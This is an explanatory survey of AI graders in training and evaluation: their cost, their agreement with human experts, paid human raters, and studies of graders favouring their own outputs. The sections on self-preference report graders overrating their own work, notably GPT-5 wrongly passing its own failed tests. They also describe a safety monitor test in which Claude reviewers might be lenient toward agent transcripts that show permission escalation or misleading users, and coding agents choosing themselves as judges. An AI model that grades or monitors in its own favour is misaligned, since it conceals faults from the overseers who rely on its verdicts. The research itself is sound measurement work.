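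In reinforcement learning, each batch of answers has to be graded before the model produces the next one. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe a small run that trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow complicated instructions. The prompts had 7.44 expert-curated criteria on average, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked each criterion in a separate call, so grading one answer took about seven calls on average.

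Each training step used 256 answers, eight for each of 32 prompts. The full run of 50 steps produced 12,800 answers and roughly 95,000 marked criteria. The grading cost about $12, or a tenth of a cent per answer. A person who took one minute per answer would need more than four hours per step and about 213 hours for the whole run. A team could share the work, but the training hardware would still be idle while they read.

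The $12 doesn't include the computing for the policy or the experts' work on the criteria. The roughly 3,000 criteria for the 402 prompts came with an existing dataset. Lambert's figure of about $500,000 is for a smaller contract for human preference data, which is a different product, so the two sums aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is so wide that a developer could pay experts to write a good many rubrics and spend less than on human preference data.

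It is less certain that the cheap grades made a better model. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25. Rao and Callison-Burch had picked that step because it scored highest on those same prompts, which probably inflates the gain. When they generated new answers and had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, grade them, the gain fell to 0.023, small enough to be chance. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some problems with content and factual accuracy remained.

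### How closely AI graders agree with experts

The low cost of AI graders would matter little if their judgements bore no relation to human ones. In one of the most careful comparisons of the two, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's and chose the better one, or called it a tie.

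Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For the main results, OpenAI had each model attempt 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person. This is a lot of work to test one model, and grading this way would be far too slow during training.

OpenAI therefore trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the professional's work as 0 and a tie as 0.5. They defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, so a tie and a clear preference counted as half agreement. By this measure, the automated grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and experts' agreement with one another was 70.8%.

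The five-point gap is more significant than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Above that baseline, the automated grader achieved about three quarters of the agreement that the experts did. The experts' own agreement was also modest, so much of what makes one piece of professional work better than another is evidently a matter of opinion, which neither kind of grader can settle reliably.

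The average also obscures the automated grader's lower agreement with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favor their own responses. Part of the drop occurs because work by capable models is harder to tell from a professional's, so experts also agree less with each other about it. But the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on models from other companies, which suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the drop. These figures alone can't show that the grader was too generous to OpenAI's models, because an agreement rate doesn't measure the direction of the errors.

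The experts' comparisons were not perfectly blind either. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but did not change their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts could therefore have guessed whose work they were judging, and their opinions of either company could have influenced their choices.

OpenAI built this grader for evaluation and still recommends expert comparison. It excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't score them reliably. For instance, the grader had no internet access and could run only Python. High agreement on the remaining tasks doesn't guarantee that such a grader would work well in training, where the policy has thousands of chances to find the grader's errors.

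A study of exam marking suggests that human labels are still worth collecting. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether university students' chemistry answers met individual marking criteria. It matched the human markers on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% when given five marked examples. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human-marked answers, reached 86.8%. A general model can grade without labels for the task, but a few hundred or a few thousand human judgements may still produce a better grader.

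This may explain one way Google uses human raters. GlobalLogic, a contractor, employs people to rate the answers of Google's AI products. WIRED reported in 2025, in an article excerpted by Slashdot, that according to internal documents it had seen, GlobalLogic seemed to be using these ratings to train an automatic system meant to replace the raters.

### What paid raters do now

Human raters remain common despite the spread of AI graders. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors in 2022. Some projects in which contractors improve OpenAI's models now involve more than 10,000 people, according to an internal document described by the news site 404 Media.

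One of these projects resembles OpenAI's early work on summaries. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for 404 Media, that hundreds of contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and criticizes several possible replies. Under the instructions, answers should be helpful and accurate, with a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

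It makes sense to keep people on these problems. A model that has learned to flatter may not be a good judge of flattery, and an automated rubric can only approximate what a real user wants. But human review also puts users' privacy at risk. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses a model to remove personal details beforehand, but the company acknowledges that some get through. Anthropic told 404 Media that it, too, uses human review to improve its models.

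Other raters write the material that AI graders use. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* quotes an account of a project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, an ideal response to each, and a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. An AI grader can apply such a checklist to any number of answers. Some of the remaining human work is much simpler. A journalist interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* labels AI-generated videos for clarity, visual errors and inappropriate content, and feels the job uses none of his journalistic skills.

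Some labels attributed to humans are produced with AI, though. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. One of the three contractors Cox interviewed admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said such dismissals happen "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the three, confirmed that it removes people when it establishes that they have used AI to complete a task.

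The evidence shows that this happens, but not how often. Three anonymous contractors can't give a reliable rate for a workforce of thousands, and companies count only the people they catch.

Contractors who use AI are hard to catch. Those who review other contractors' work have internal instructions not to use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Most of these clues depend on written comments. A contractor who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on the one it picks leaves little trace apart from the time taken.

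If the chatbot is related to the model being trained, its preferences enter the data as human judgments. The developer then doesn't know it is using AI feedback, so it can't apply the checks it would use for an AI grader. Cox doesn't report which AI tools the contractors used or whether they used them to choose between answers, so this is possible but undocumented.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. Random labels make an AI grader look worse than it is, because even a perfect grader can match them only by chance. Labels secretly made by AI can make the grader look better than it is, because it may share the preferences of the AI that made them. A developer that checks its AI grader against paid raters therefore needs to know how the raters chose their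 labels, as well as how often the grader agrees with them.

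## Do AI graders prefer their own writing?

Many AI graders rate their own writing higher than other graders do, but some rate it lower. Researchers have tested three different effects that they call self-preference. A grader may favour its own text even when nothing in the prompt reveals the author. It may prefer text by AI models in general to text by people. Or it may give a higher score to any text labelled as its own, whoever wrote it. The same grader can show one of these effects and lack another, or even show the opposite of another.

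The earliest name for the problem is "self-enhancement bias". *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits the term to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an influential paper on using chatbots to judge other chatbots' answers. Psychologists use "self-enhancement" for people's habit of seeing themselves too favorably.

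### A grader's own text, without a name on it

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest spread between graders. Ten models judged pairs of anonymous answers to the prompts in Arena Hard, a chatbot benchmark. The researchers used each judge's verdicts to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A model's rating rises when its answer wins and falls when it loses, and unexpected results change it more than expected ones. In this study, a win over an equally rated opponent added 16 points.

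The researchers then compared the rating each judge gave itself with the average rating it got from the other judges. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, while GLM-4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rated itself 90% higher. On a second set of 100 open-ended prompts, self-ratings ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it.

The direction of these deviations is more informative than their size. Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero point, and only the differences between them are meaningful. A lead of 100 points is 10% of a rating of 1,000 but 50% of a rating of 200. The comparison also treats the other judges as the standard. If they underrated GLM-4-Flash, the higher rating it gave its own answers was partly correct.

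Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found a more uniform pattern in image captions. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for reference and once without. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale to correct for some graders being stricter than others. For each model's captions, they measured how far each grader's scores differed from the average of all twelve graders. Better captions get higher scores from every grader, so quality alone doesn't make a model's scores for its own captions stand out from the average.

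All twelve graders rated their own captions higher than the average grader did, whether or not they had human captions for reference. InternVL2.5-8B was the most extreme, rating its own captions 3.02 standard deviations above the average when it had the human captions. With twelve graders, the highest possible value is about 3.3, so most of the disagreement over InternVL's captions came from InternVL. This measure shows how unusual a grader's rating is, not how many points the grader adds to its own score. In one example of unadjusted scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80 out of 1, and GPT-4o gave them 0.69.

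Koyama and colleagues also found family bias, in which a model favours the outputs of related models. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, favoured captions by other LLaVA models. The researchers suspect that shared components and overlapping training data cause this.

GPT-4o underrated its own answers on Arena Hard in one study and overrated its own captions in the other, so a grader's bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. The studies also measured bias differently, which may explain some of the difference in results.

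Writing style could explain the results of such tests, so Chae and colleagues designed one in which the graders wrote nothing. They gave ten models a pool of 200 prewritten sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

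The same ten models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence, without seeing who had made them. Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average than the rest. The difference was statistically significant for Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored their own selections significantly lower. Kimi K2.6 scored its own more than a point higher, though nearly every other grader also gave Kimi's selections high scores. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, and left out two graders that gave nearly everything similar scores, the average preference disappeared.

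### AI text against human text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models to recommend one of two products on sale, one of two papers for a literature review, or one of two films to buy. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a model.

The experiment used 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films. To write a product description, a model received the product's title and a list of features GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. To write an abstract, it received the rest of the paper and a target length, because without a target, models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the originals. For a film, it received only the title and year, so it had to recall the plot.

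Five models chose from every pair in both orders. For comparison, 13 research assistants (six for each kind of item) chose between the same kinds of text without knowing which text a model had written.

| Item | Writer of the AI text | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
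| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

People sometimes preferred the AI text too, perhaps because it was better, so Laurito and colleagues count as bias only how much more often the models preferred it than people did. For text by GPT-4, this bias was 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. They found no such bias for films described by GPT-3.5.

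The human baseline used only six research assistants per item type, and they may not be typical shoppers or film buyers. The researchers call this part of the study preliminary. The choice of raters is unlikely to explain a gap of 53 points, but a different six people might well have closed the gap of 12. All five models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages apply to an older generation of graders.

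On the other hand, a tendency to pick the first option may have hidden some of the bias. GPT-4 chose the first film in about 73% of its valid answers. For example, a model that automatically picked the first option in 80% of cases and chose the AI text in 90% of the remaining 20% would choose the AI text only 58% of the time, averaged over both orders.

Under GRPO, an equal bonus for all AI text would cancel out. A general preference for AI text matters when an AI judge chooses between human and AI text, either to filter examples for supervised fine-tuning or to compare a model's work with a professional's, as OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval did.

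### Whatever carries the grader's name

Chae and colleagues reused their story selections to isolate the effect of a label. For each grader, they found 40 pairs in which it had scored its own selection and another model's almost equally in the blind test. The grader then scored each selection twice more, once labeled as its "own selection" and once attributed to "another language model".

The researchers avoided real model names because a model's reputation could affect its scores. They describe an earlier study of three commercial models in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. This made Claude seem biased towards itself and Gemini biased against itself.

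The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, compared with the "other" label. The true author made almost no difference. The two groups of selections averaged 4.92 and 4.91 under the "own" label, and 4.50 and 4.48 under the "other" label.

The table sets the effect of the label beside each grader's result in the blind test.

| Grader | Blind test: own selections minus others' | Label test: "own" label minus "other" label |
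|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | +0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.30 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | +0.19 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.65 |

All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label, including those that had marked their own selections down in the blind test. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had marked its own selections down the most, but the label raised its scores more than any other grader's.

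The gap arose differently across graders. Six raised their blind scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their scores under "own" but did not lower them under "other". GPT-5.5 kept its scores about the same under "own" and lowered them by 0.34 points under "other".

The effect was smaller for full research proposals than for story selections. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten and the novelty score by slightly more, but it lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

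Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether models favour their own names when there is no text to grade. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of positive and negative words, and asked it to put one name beside each word. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 answered in their own favour 87% to 98% of the time.

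GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers used the API, the interface through which other software calls a model. It favoured its own name only 51% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. This is probably because the website sends the model hidden instructions identifying it as ChatGPT, and the API does not. When the researchers added one line with that information, the preference returned at 91% to 94%. When the line identified GPT-4o as Gemini or Claude instead, it favoured that rival over GPT more than 99% of the time. GPT-4o also preferred OpenAI to Google in 98% of answers when told it was ChatGPT, but in 10% when told it was a rival model.

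Lehr and colleagues next asked the models for advice on practical decisions. In one case, a job applicant had praised one model and dismissed another. The other cases concerned security software and a medical chatbot, each built on one model or its rival. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests, but the differences were much smaller than in the word task. When GPT-4o was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it gave an applicant who praised GPT an average rating of 5.17 and one who praised Gemini 4.98. All four exceptions came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favoured the rival in one of them. The word "extreme" in the paper's title therefore fits the word associations better than the decisions, and no model graded its own writing in any of the tests.

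These results suggest that graders' prompts matter, because graders often run through an API. A grader with no information about its identity may be unable to favour its own name.

Anthropic has a practical reason to test for this bias. Claude models review the behaviour of other Claude models in its safety tests, so a lenient reviewer could conceal a problem. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes the test:

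1. A weaker model, different from all the graders in the test, carries out invented tasks as an agent. In some transcripts it does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user.
2. The grader reads a transcript and scores how safely the agent behaved.
3. The prompt attributes the transcript either to Claude or to another frontier model. Some versions also remind the grader that it is Claude.
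4. Anthropic checks whether the grader is more lenient when the transcript carries Claude's name.

The transcripts come from a separate model, which keeps the grader from recognizing its own work, so the test measures only the effect of the label. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards "Claude", especially after the reminder. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scores differed by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Sonnet 4.6 fell in between, with noticeable favouritism in three of the four variants. Scores from an earlier version of Mythos Preview differed by less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero.

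Models' bias toward their own writing has not steadily faded in newer versions. Anthropic observed it again in Opus 4.7, but its June 2026 card reported no significant bias in Mythos 5. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a clear bias in Mythos 5.1, the first since Opus 4.7, though it was only 0.1 points out of ten.

A difference that small will rarely turn a bad review into a good one. But the test can't detect whether a grader favours familiar reasoning or style, because the transcripts are identical under both labels. This limitation matters elsewhere in the Mythos Preview card, where Opus 4.6 scored how well the new model followed Claude's constitution. Anthropic warned that a model may score higher just because it reasons like its grader. It doubted that such biases had much effect, and cited an earlier self-preference test from the Opus 4.6 card. If that test also changed only the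 label, it is weak evidence about the effect of shared reasoning.

### Tests that found no favour for the grader's own name

In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) looked for the same effect in cybersecurity. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok planned defences against seven kinds of attack, including ransomware and the theft of payment card data. Each plan was a set of security measures within a budget. The four models then rated anonymous plans on a scale from 1 ("very bad") to 6 ("excellent").

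In a second round, every plan carried the wrong name. ChatGPT's plan appeared as Claude's, Claude's as Gemini's, Gemini's as Grok's and Grok's as ChatGPT's. If a grader favoured its own name, it should have rated the rival's plan under that name higher than before.

Putting a grader's name on a rival's plan changed the grader's score by an average of 0.0 points across 108 comparisons. On average, ChatGPT raised its score by 0.33 points and Claude by 0.11, while Gemini lowered its score by 0.26 and Grok by 0.19. The median change was zero for each grader. Gemini and Grok, the two that lowered their scores, were also the two that had rated their own plans slightly higher than the other models' plans in the anonymous round.

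These graders did respond to other labels. When Malacaria and Zhang labelled a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44. Labelling the best plan a "poor strategy" lowered its rating by 0.44 points. The null result therefore can't be explained by graders ignoring labels.

The experiment made only 27 comparisons per grader, so it is hard to tell whether the individual shifts were real or due to chance. It also compared a grader's own name with no name, whereas Anthropic and Chae and colleagues compared it with another author's label. A grader that marked down other models without raising its own score, as GPT-5.5 did in the story test, would have shown no bias here.

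Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* also found that coding agents did not favour their own company. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.3, running in OpenAI's Codex, graded 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality. The experimenters randomly attributed the code to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or no one, and repeated the test five times.

Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code with its own company's label. Claude graded code with the two AI labels about equally, and Codex graded code with its own label slightly higher than code with Claude's. Both gave their highest grades to code with the human label. The post doesn't give exact figures for this experiment, so it is unclear how small a bias the test could have detected.

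The preference for the human label contrasts with Laurito and colleagues' finding that models preferred AI prose when neither text had a label. The tasks and models differ, but the two results are compatible, because a grader can favor the style of AI text and also favor text labeled as human. Code leaves less room for opinion than a story or a product description, which may weaken the effect of any label. Chae and colleagues didn't test tasks with checkable answers and leave open whether their label effect would appear there.

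The same coding agents strongly favoured their own company's models when they had to choose one. Free Systems gave them 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election or judging the results of a clinical trial, and asked them to design an evaluation system and assign models to judge. When the prompt listed no candidates, both agents almost always chose themselves. When it recommended each agent's main rival, Codex often chose the rival, but Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code still chose itself 92% of the time.

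The same model chose itself only 7% of the time when used through the API, without Claude Code's built-in instructions, despite an identical recommendation. The experimenters suspect that those instructions prompted Claude to prefer Claude in general. A developer who lets a coding agent set up the grading may end up with a grader from the agent's own company, even if that agent grades fairly when someone else assigns it the job.

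## How much of the preference is undeserved?

A grader may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. A model that writes the better answer to eight questions out of ten should choose its own eight times out of ten, so a high rate of choosing its own answers is weak evidence of bias.

The other innocent explanation, which is harder to spot, is that questions a model answers badly tend to be hard for it, and may be just as hard for it to grade. If it has to guess between its own wrong answer and a correct one, it will choose its own about half the time. It would do the same with anyone else's wrong answer, but a researcher who counts only how often it prefers its own wrong answers will record those guesses as self-preference.

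Once researchers control for both explanations, most of the apparent favouritism disappears. Some graders, including several strong ones, still favour their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes.

### Splitting the bias in two

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out the problem with a short formula. It requires a reference label for each comparison, meaning an independent verdict on which answer is better, and it uses three quantities:

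- accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the grader's own answer is truly better
- deserved self-preference, the average probability that the grader chooses its own answer when that answer is better
- undeserved self-preference, the same probability when its own answer is worse

The bias is how much more often the grader chooses itself than it should. This works out as:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × undeserved self-preference − accuracy × (1 − deserved self-preference)

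Suppose accuracy is 0.6, undeserved self-preference is 0.4 and deserved self-preference is 0.8. In 100 comparisons, the grader's own answer is better in 60, and the grader chooses it in 48 of those. Its answer is worse in the other 40, and the grader chooses it in 16 of those. The grader therefore chooses its own answer 64 times when it should do so 60 times, a bias of 0.04. The formula gives the same result: 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04.

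The overall bias is small because most of the 28 wrong verdicts cancel out, with 16 in the grader's favour and 12 against it. If undeserved self-preference were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the errors would cancel exactly and the bias would be zero, even though the grader would still choose its own worse answer in 12 of 40 cases. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on undeserved self-preference instead of the overall bias.

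### Questions with known answers

The most reliable reference labels come from tasks where a program can check the answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), a large set of multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+). The graders were 11 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 families. Each grader compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models. It judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

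Models that solved more of the tasks chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. They were also better graders. Chen, Wei and colleagues looked at comparisons in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a MATH500 problem, that answer was right 96.6% of the time, so most of its self-preference was deserved.

When only the other model's answer was right, however, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer in 86% of cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models were generally more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong, although this trend was weaker for programming.

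Both findings can be true because a strong model makes few mistakes. If a model is right in 96 of 100 comparisons and chooses its own answer in all 96, and in three of the four where it is wrong, then 97% of its votes for itself are correct, but it has also chosen 75% of its own wrong answers. That 75% is based on only four cases. Roytburg and colleagues also had a small sample when they reproduced the MATH500 experiment, with just 20 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-72B.

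Chen, Wei and colleagues interpreted the result as a sign of overconfidence. But problems that a 72-billion-parameter model gets wrong are probably hard to grade too, and the experiment didn't test how the model would have judged another model's wrong answer to the same problem.

### Reference labels for open-ended answers

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. For these, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined verdict of three unrelated models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the reference label. Its DBG score is the win rate a grader gives its own answers minus the win rate the three reference models give those same answers. A score above zero indicates self-preference.

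The choice of reference can change whether a model appears to favor itself. Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B and gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. Llama judged the same pairs and gave Qwen 50.0%, which makes Qwen look slightly biased. But the three reference models gave Qwen 54.5%, which means it had underrated itself by 2.2 points.

The reference labels are imperfect. On 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, compared with about 54% expected by chance given the overall win rates. Those win rates were close, at 66% and 63%, because errors on individual pairs largely cancelled out. The labels are therefore more reliable for measuring an average bias than for judging any single pair.

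Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. The researchers suggested that larger models are fairer graders.

A grader that flipped a coin could also get a high DBG score. It would give its own answers a win rate of 50%, and if the reference models gave them only 8%, the score would be 42 points without favouritism. The DBG score corrects for the quality of the answers but not for the grader's inability to judge them.

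### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues added the missing control:

1. They take a question on which the grader's own answer lost to a rival's, according to the reference label.
2. They record the probability that the grader chooses its own losing answer over the rival's.
3. They replace the grader's answer with one from another model that also lost to the same rival on the same question.
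4. They record the probability that the grader chooses this substitute over the rival's answer.
5. They subtract the second probability from the first.

If a grader gives its own wrong answer a 45% chance and the substitute 40%, only the five-percentage-point difference counts as self-preference. When several models gave losing answers, the researchers tried each one as the substitute and averaged the results.

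They applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, including those of both Chen teams, and analyzed 37,448 pairs. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect. Half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no self-preference or a preference in the other direction. The introduction and conclusion make clear that 10.4% of the effect remained, though the abstract could be misread as saying that 89.6% did.

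The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, one for each grader and task. The reduction exceeds 100% where a grader preferred the substitutes to its own losing answers. Counting every such case as 100% would lower the average to about 85%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on those cases.

The control also explains the pattern by model size. The table shows the average probability that Qwen2.5 models chose a worse answer over a better one from Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval.

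| Parameters of the grader | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest model chose effectively at random, whichever model had written the answer. The largest chose worse answers far less often, but it was twice as likely to choose a worse answer if it had written that answer itself. The DBG score falls as models get larger because it mostly reflects the first column of percentages, even though the preference specific to the grader's own answers grows.

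Other large models' undeserved self-preference still clearly exceeded the control on some tasks. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B's was 54.1%, 20 points above the control. Llama 3.3 70B exceeded the control by 23.3 points on MMLU but did not exceed it on MATH500. GPT-4, an older model, instead preferred other models' inferior news summaries to its own by about 18 to 23 points.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the part that disappeared to uncertainty, because they found that a grader was about as uncertain over its own losing answer as over a substitute, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two. However, the subtraction removes anything that leads a grader to favor wrong answers, whoever wrote them. If a grader favors the typical style of AI prose, and the substitutes share that style, the subtraction will remove that preference too. The 89.6% is therefore better described as the part that isn't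 specific to the grader's own answers, since guessing may not explain all of it.

A more serious doubt is whether the remaining preference is undeserved, since two answers can lose to the same rival without being equally bad. A 32-billion-parameter model's losing answers may be nearly good enough to win, while the answers substituted for them include weaker models' obvious failures. A fair grader would then prefer its own losing answers, and this preference would be stronger in larger graders.

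To check for this, the researchers compared each grader's overall win rate with that of the models supplying its substitutes, and the two closely matched. They also repeated the analysis of the mathematics, knowledge and programming tasks using only the two substitute models closest to the grader in accuracy. The average excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, where the standard error was almost as large as the 3.9-point estimate. Both estimates remained positive, so this check supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

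### Program-checked criteria

A grader using a rubric only has to decide whether an answer meets a stated criterion, which might leave less room for favouritism. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with 12 models that served as both writers and graders. One experiment used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Each criterion was a unit test, and the grader judged whether a program would pass it. The correct verdict came from running the program.

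Researchers measured how often a grader marked its own programs as passing tests they had failed, then divided this by the grader's rate of the same error on programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. The table shows how this is possible.

| Grader | Accuracy of all verdicts | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failed tests wrongly passed | Ratio |
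|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's programs failed only 337 of 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 (38%) of those failures. Each grader gave roughly 68,000 verdicts across the 12 writers, so these 128 errors are less than 0.2% of GPT-5's total and barely affect its accuracy. Its ratio is so high (about 20) because it wrongly passed only 1.9% of the failures by unrelated models' programs. If it had wrongly passed 19% of them, its ratio would have been 2, even though it would have been just as lenient towards itself.

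Gemma 3 12B had no self-preference by this measure, but it passed about 60% of all failing programs. Its ratio is therefore not a good reason to choose it over GPT-5 as a grader.

Pombal and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.6 to 24.6 for GPT-5's ratio, but this interval is probably too narrow. They treated each failed test as independent evidence, even though the tests came from only 177 problems and one faulty program can fail many tests for the same reason.

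They also checked whether GPT-5's faulty programs are just harder to recognize. Using a control similar to that of Roytburg and colleagues, they looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own program 7.1 times as often as GPT-OSS-120B's, 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen3 235B's. Each ratio is based on 209 to 247 tests and has a wide margin of error. Even when two programs fail the same test, one program's fault may be easier to spot.

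Some of GPT-5's mistakes seem to be hard for any grader to catch. GPT-OSS-120B, also made by OpenAI, wrongly passed about 30% of GPT-5's failed tests but only 20% of its own. Family bias could explain that, but a panel of models from five different developers made similar mistakes. The panel (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B) decided by majority vote, and it wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one vote, so each of these errors required votes from at least two other models.

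The panel was still a large improvement on GPT-5 alone. It also lowered the ratio for the Claude, Llama and Gemma members, but not for Qwen3 235B, which hadn't favoured itself in the first place. On IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as "no commas", the panel's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Self-preference was also smaller there. Eleven of the 12 graders had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.5 came from seven wrongly passed instructions out of 32.

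### Scores on medical conversations

Pombal and colleagues then used HealthBench, whose criteria include matters of opinion such as tone. No program can mark these, so they used the majority verdict of five models from different developers as the reference. For each grader, they calculated how far its scores for its own answers were above or below the reference scores, then subtracted its average difference across all 12 models. The result is the shift in the grader's scores for its own answers, in points on a 100-point scale.

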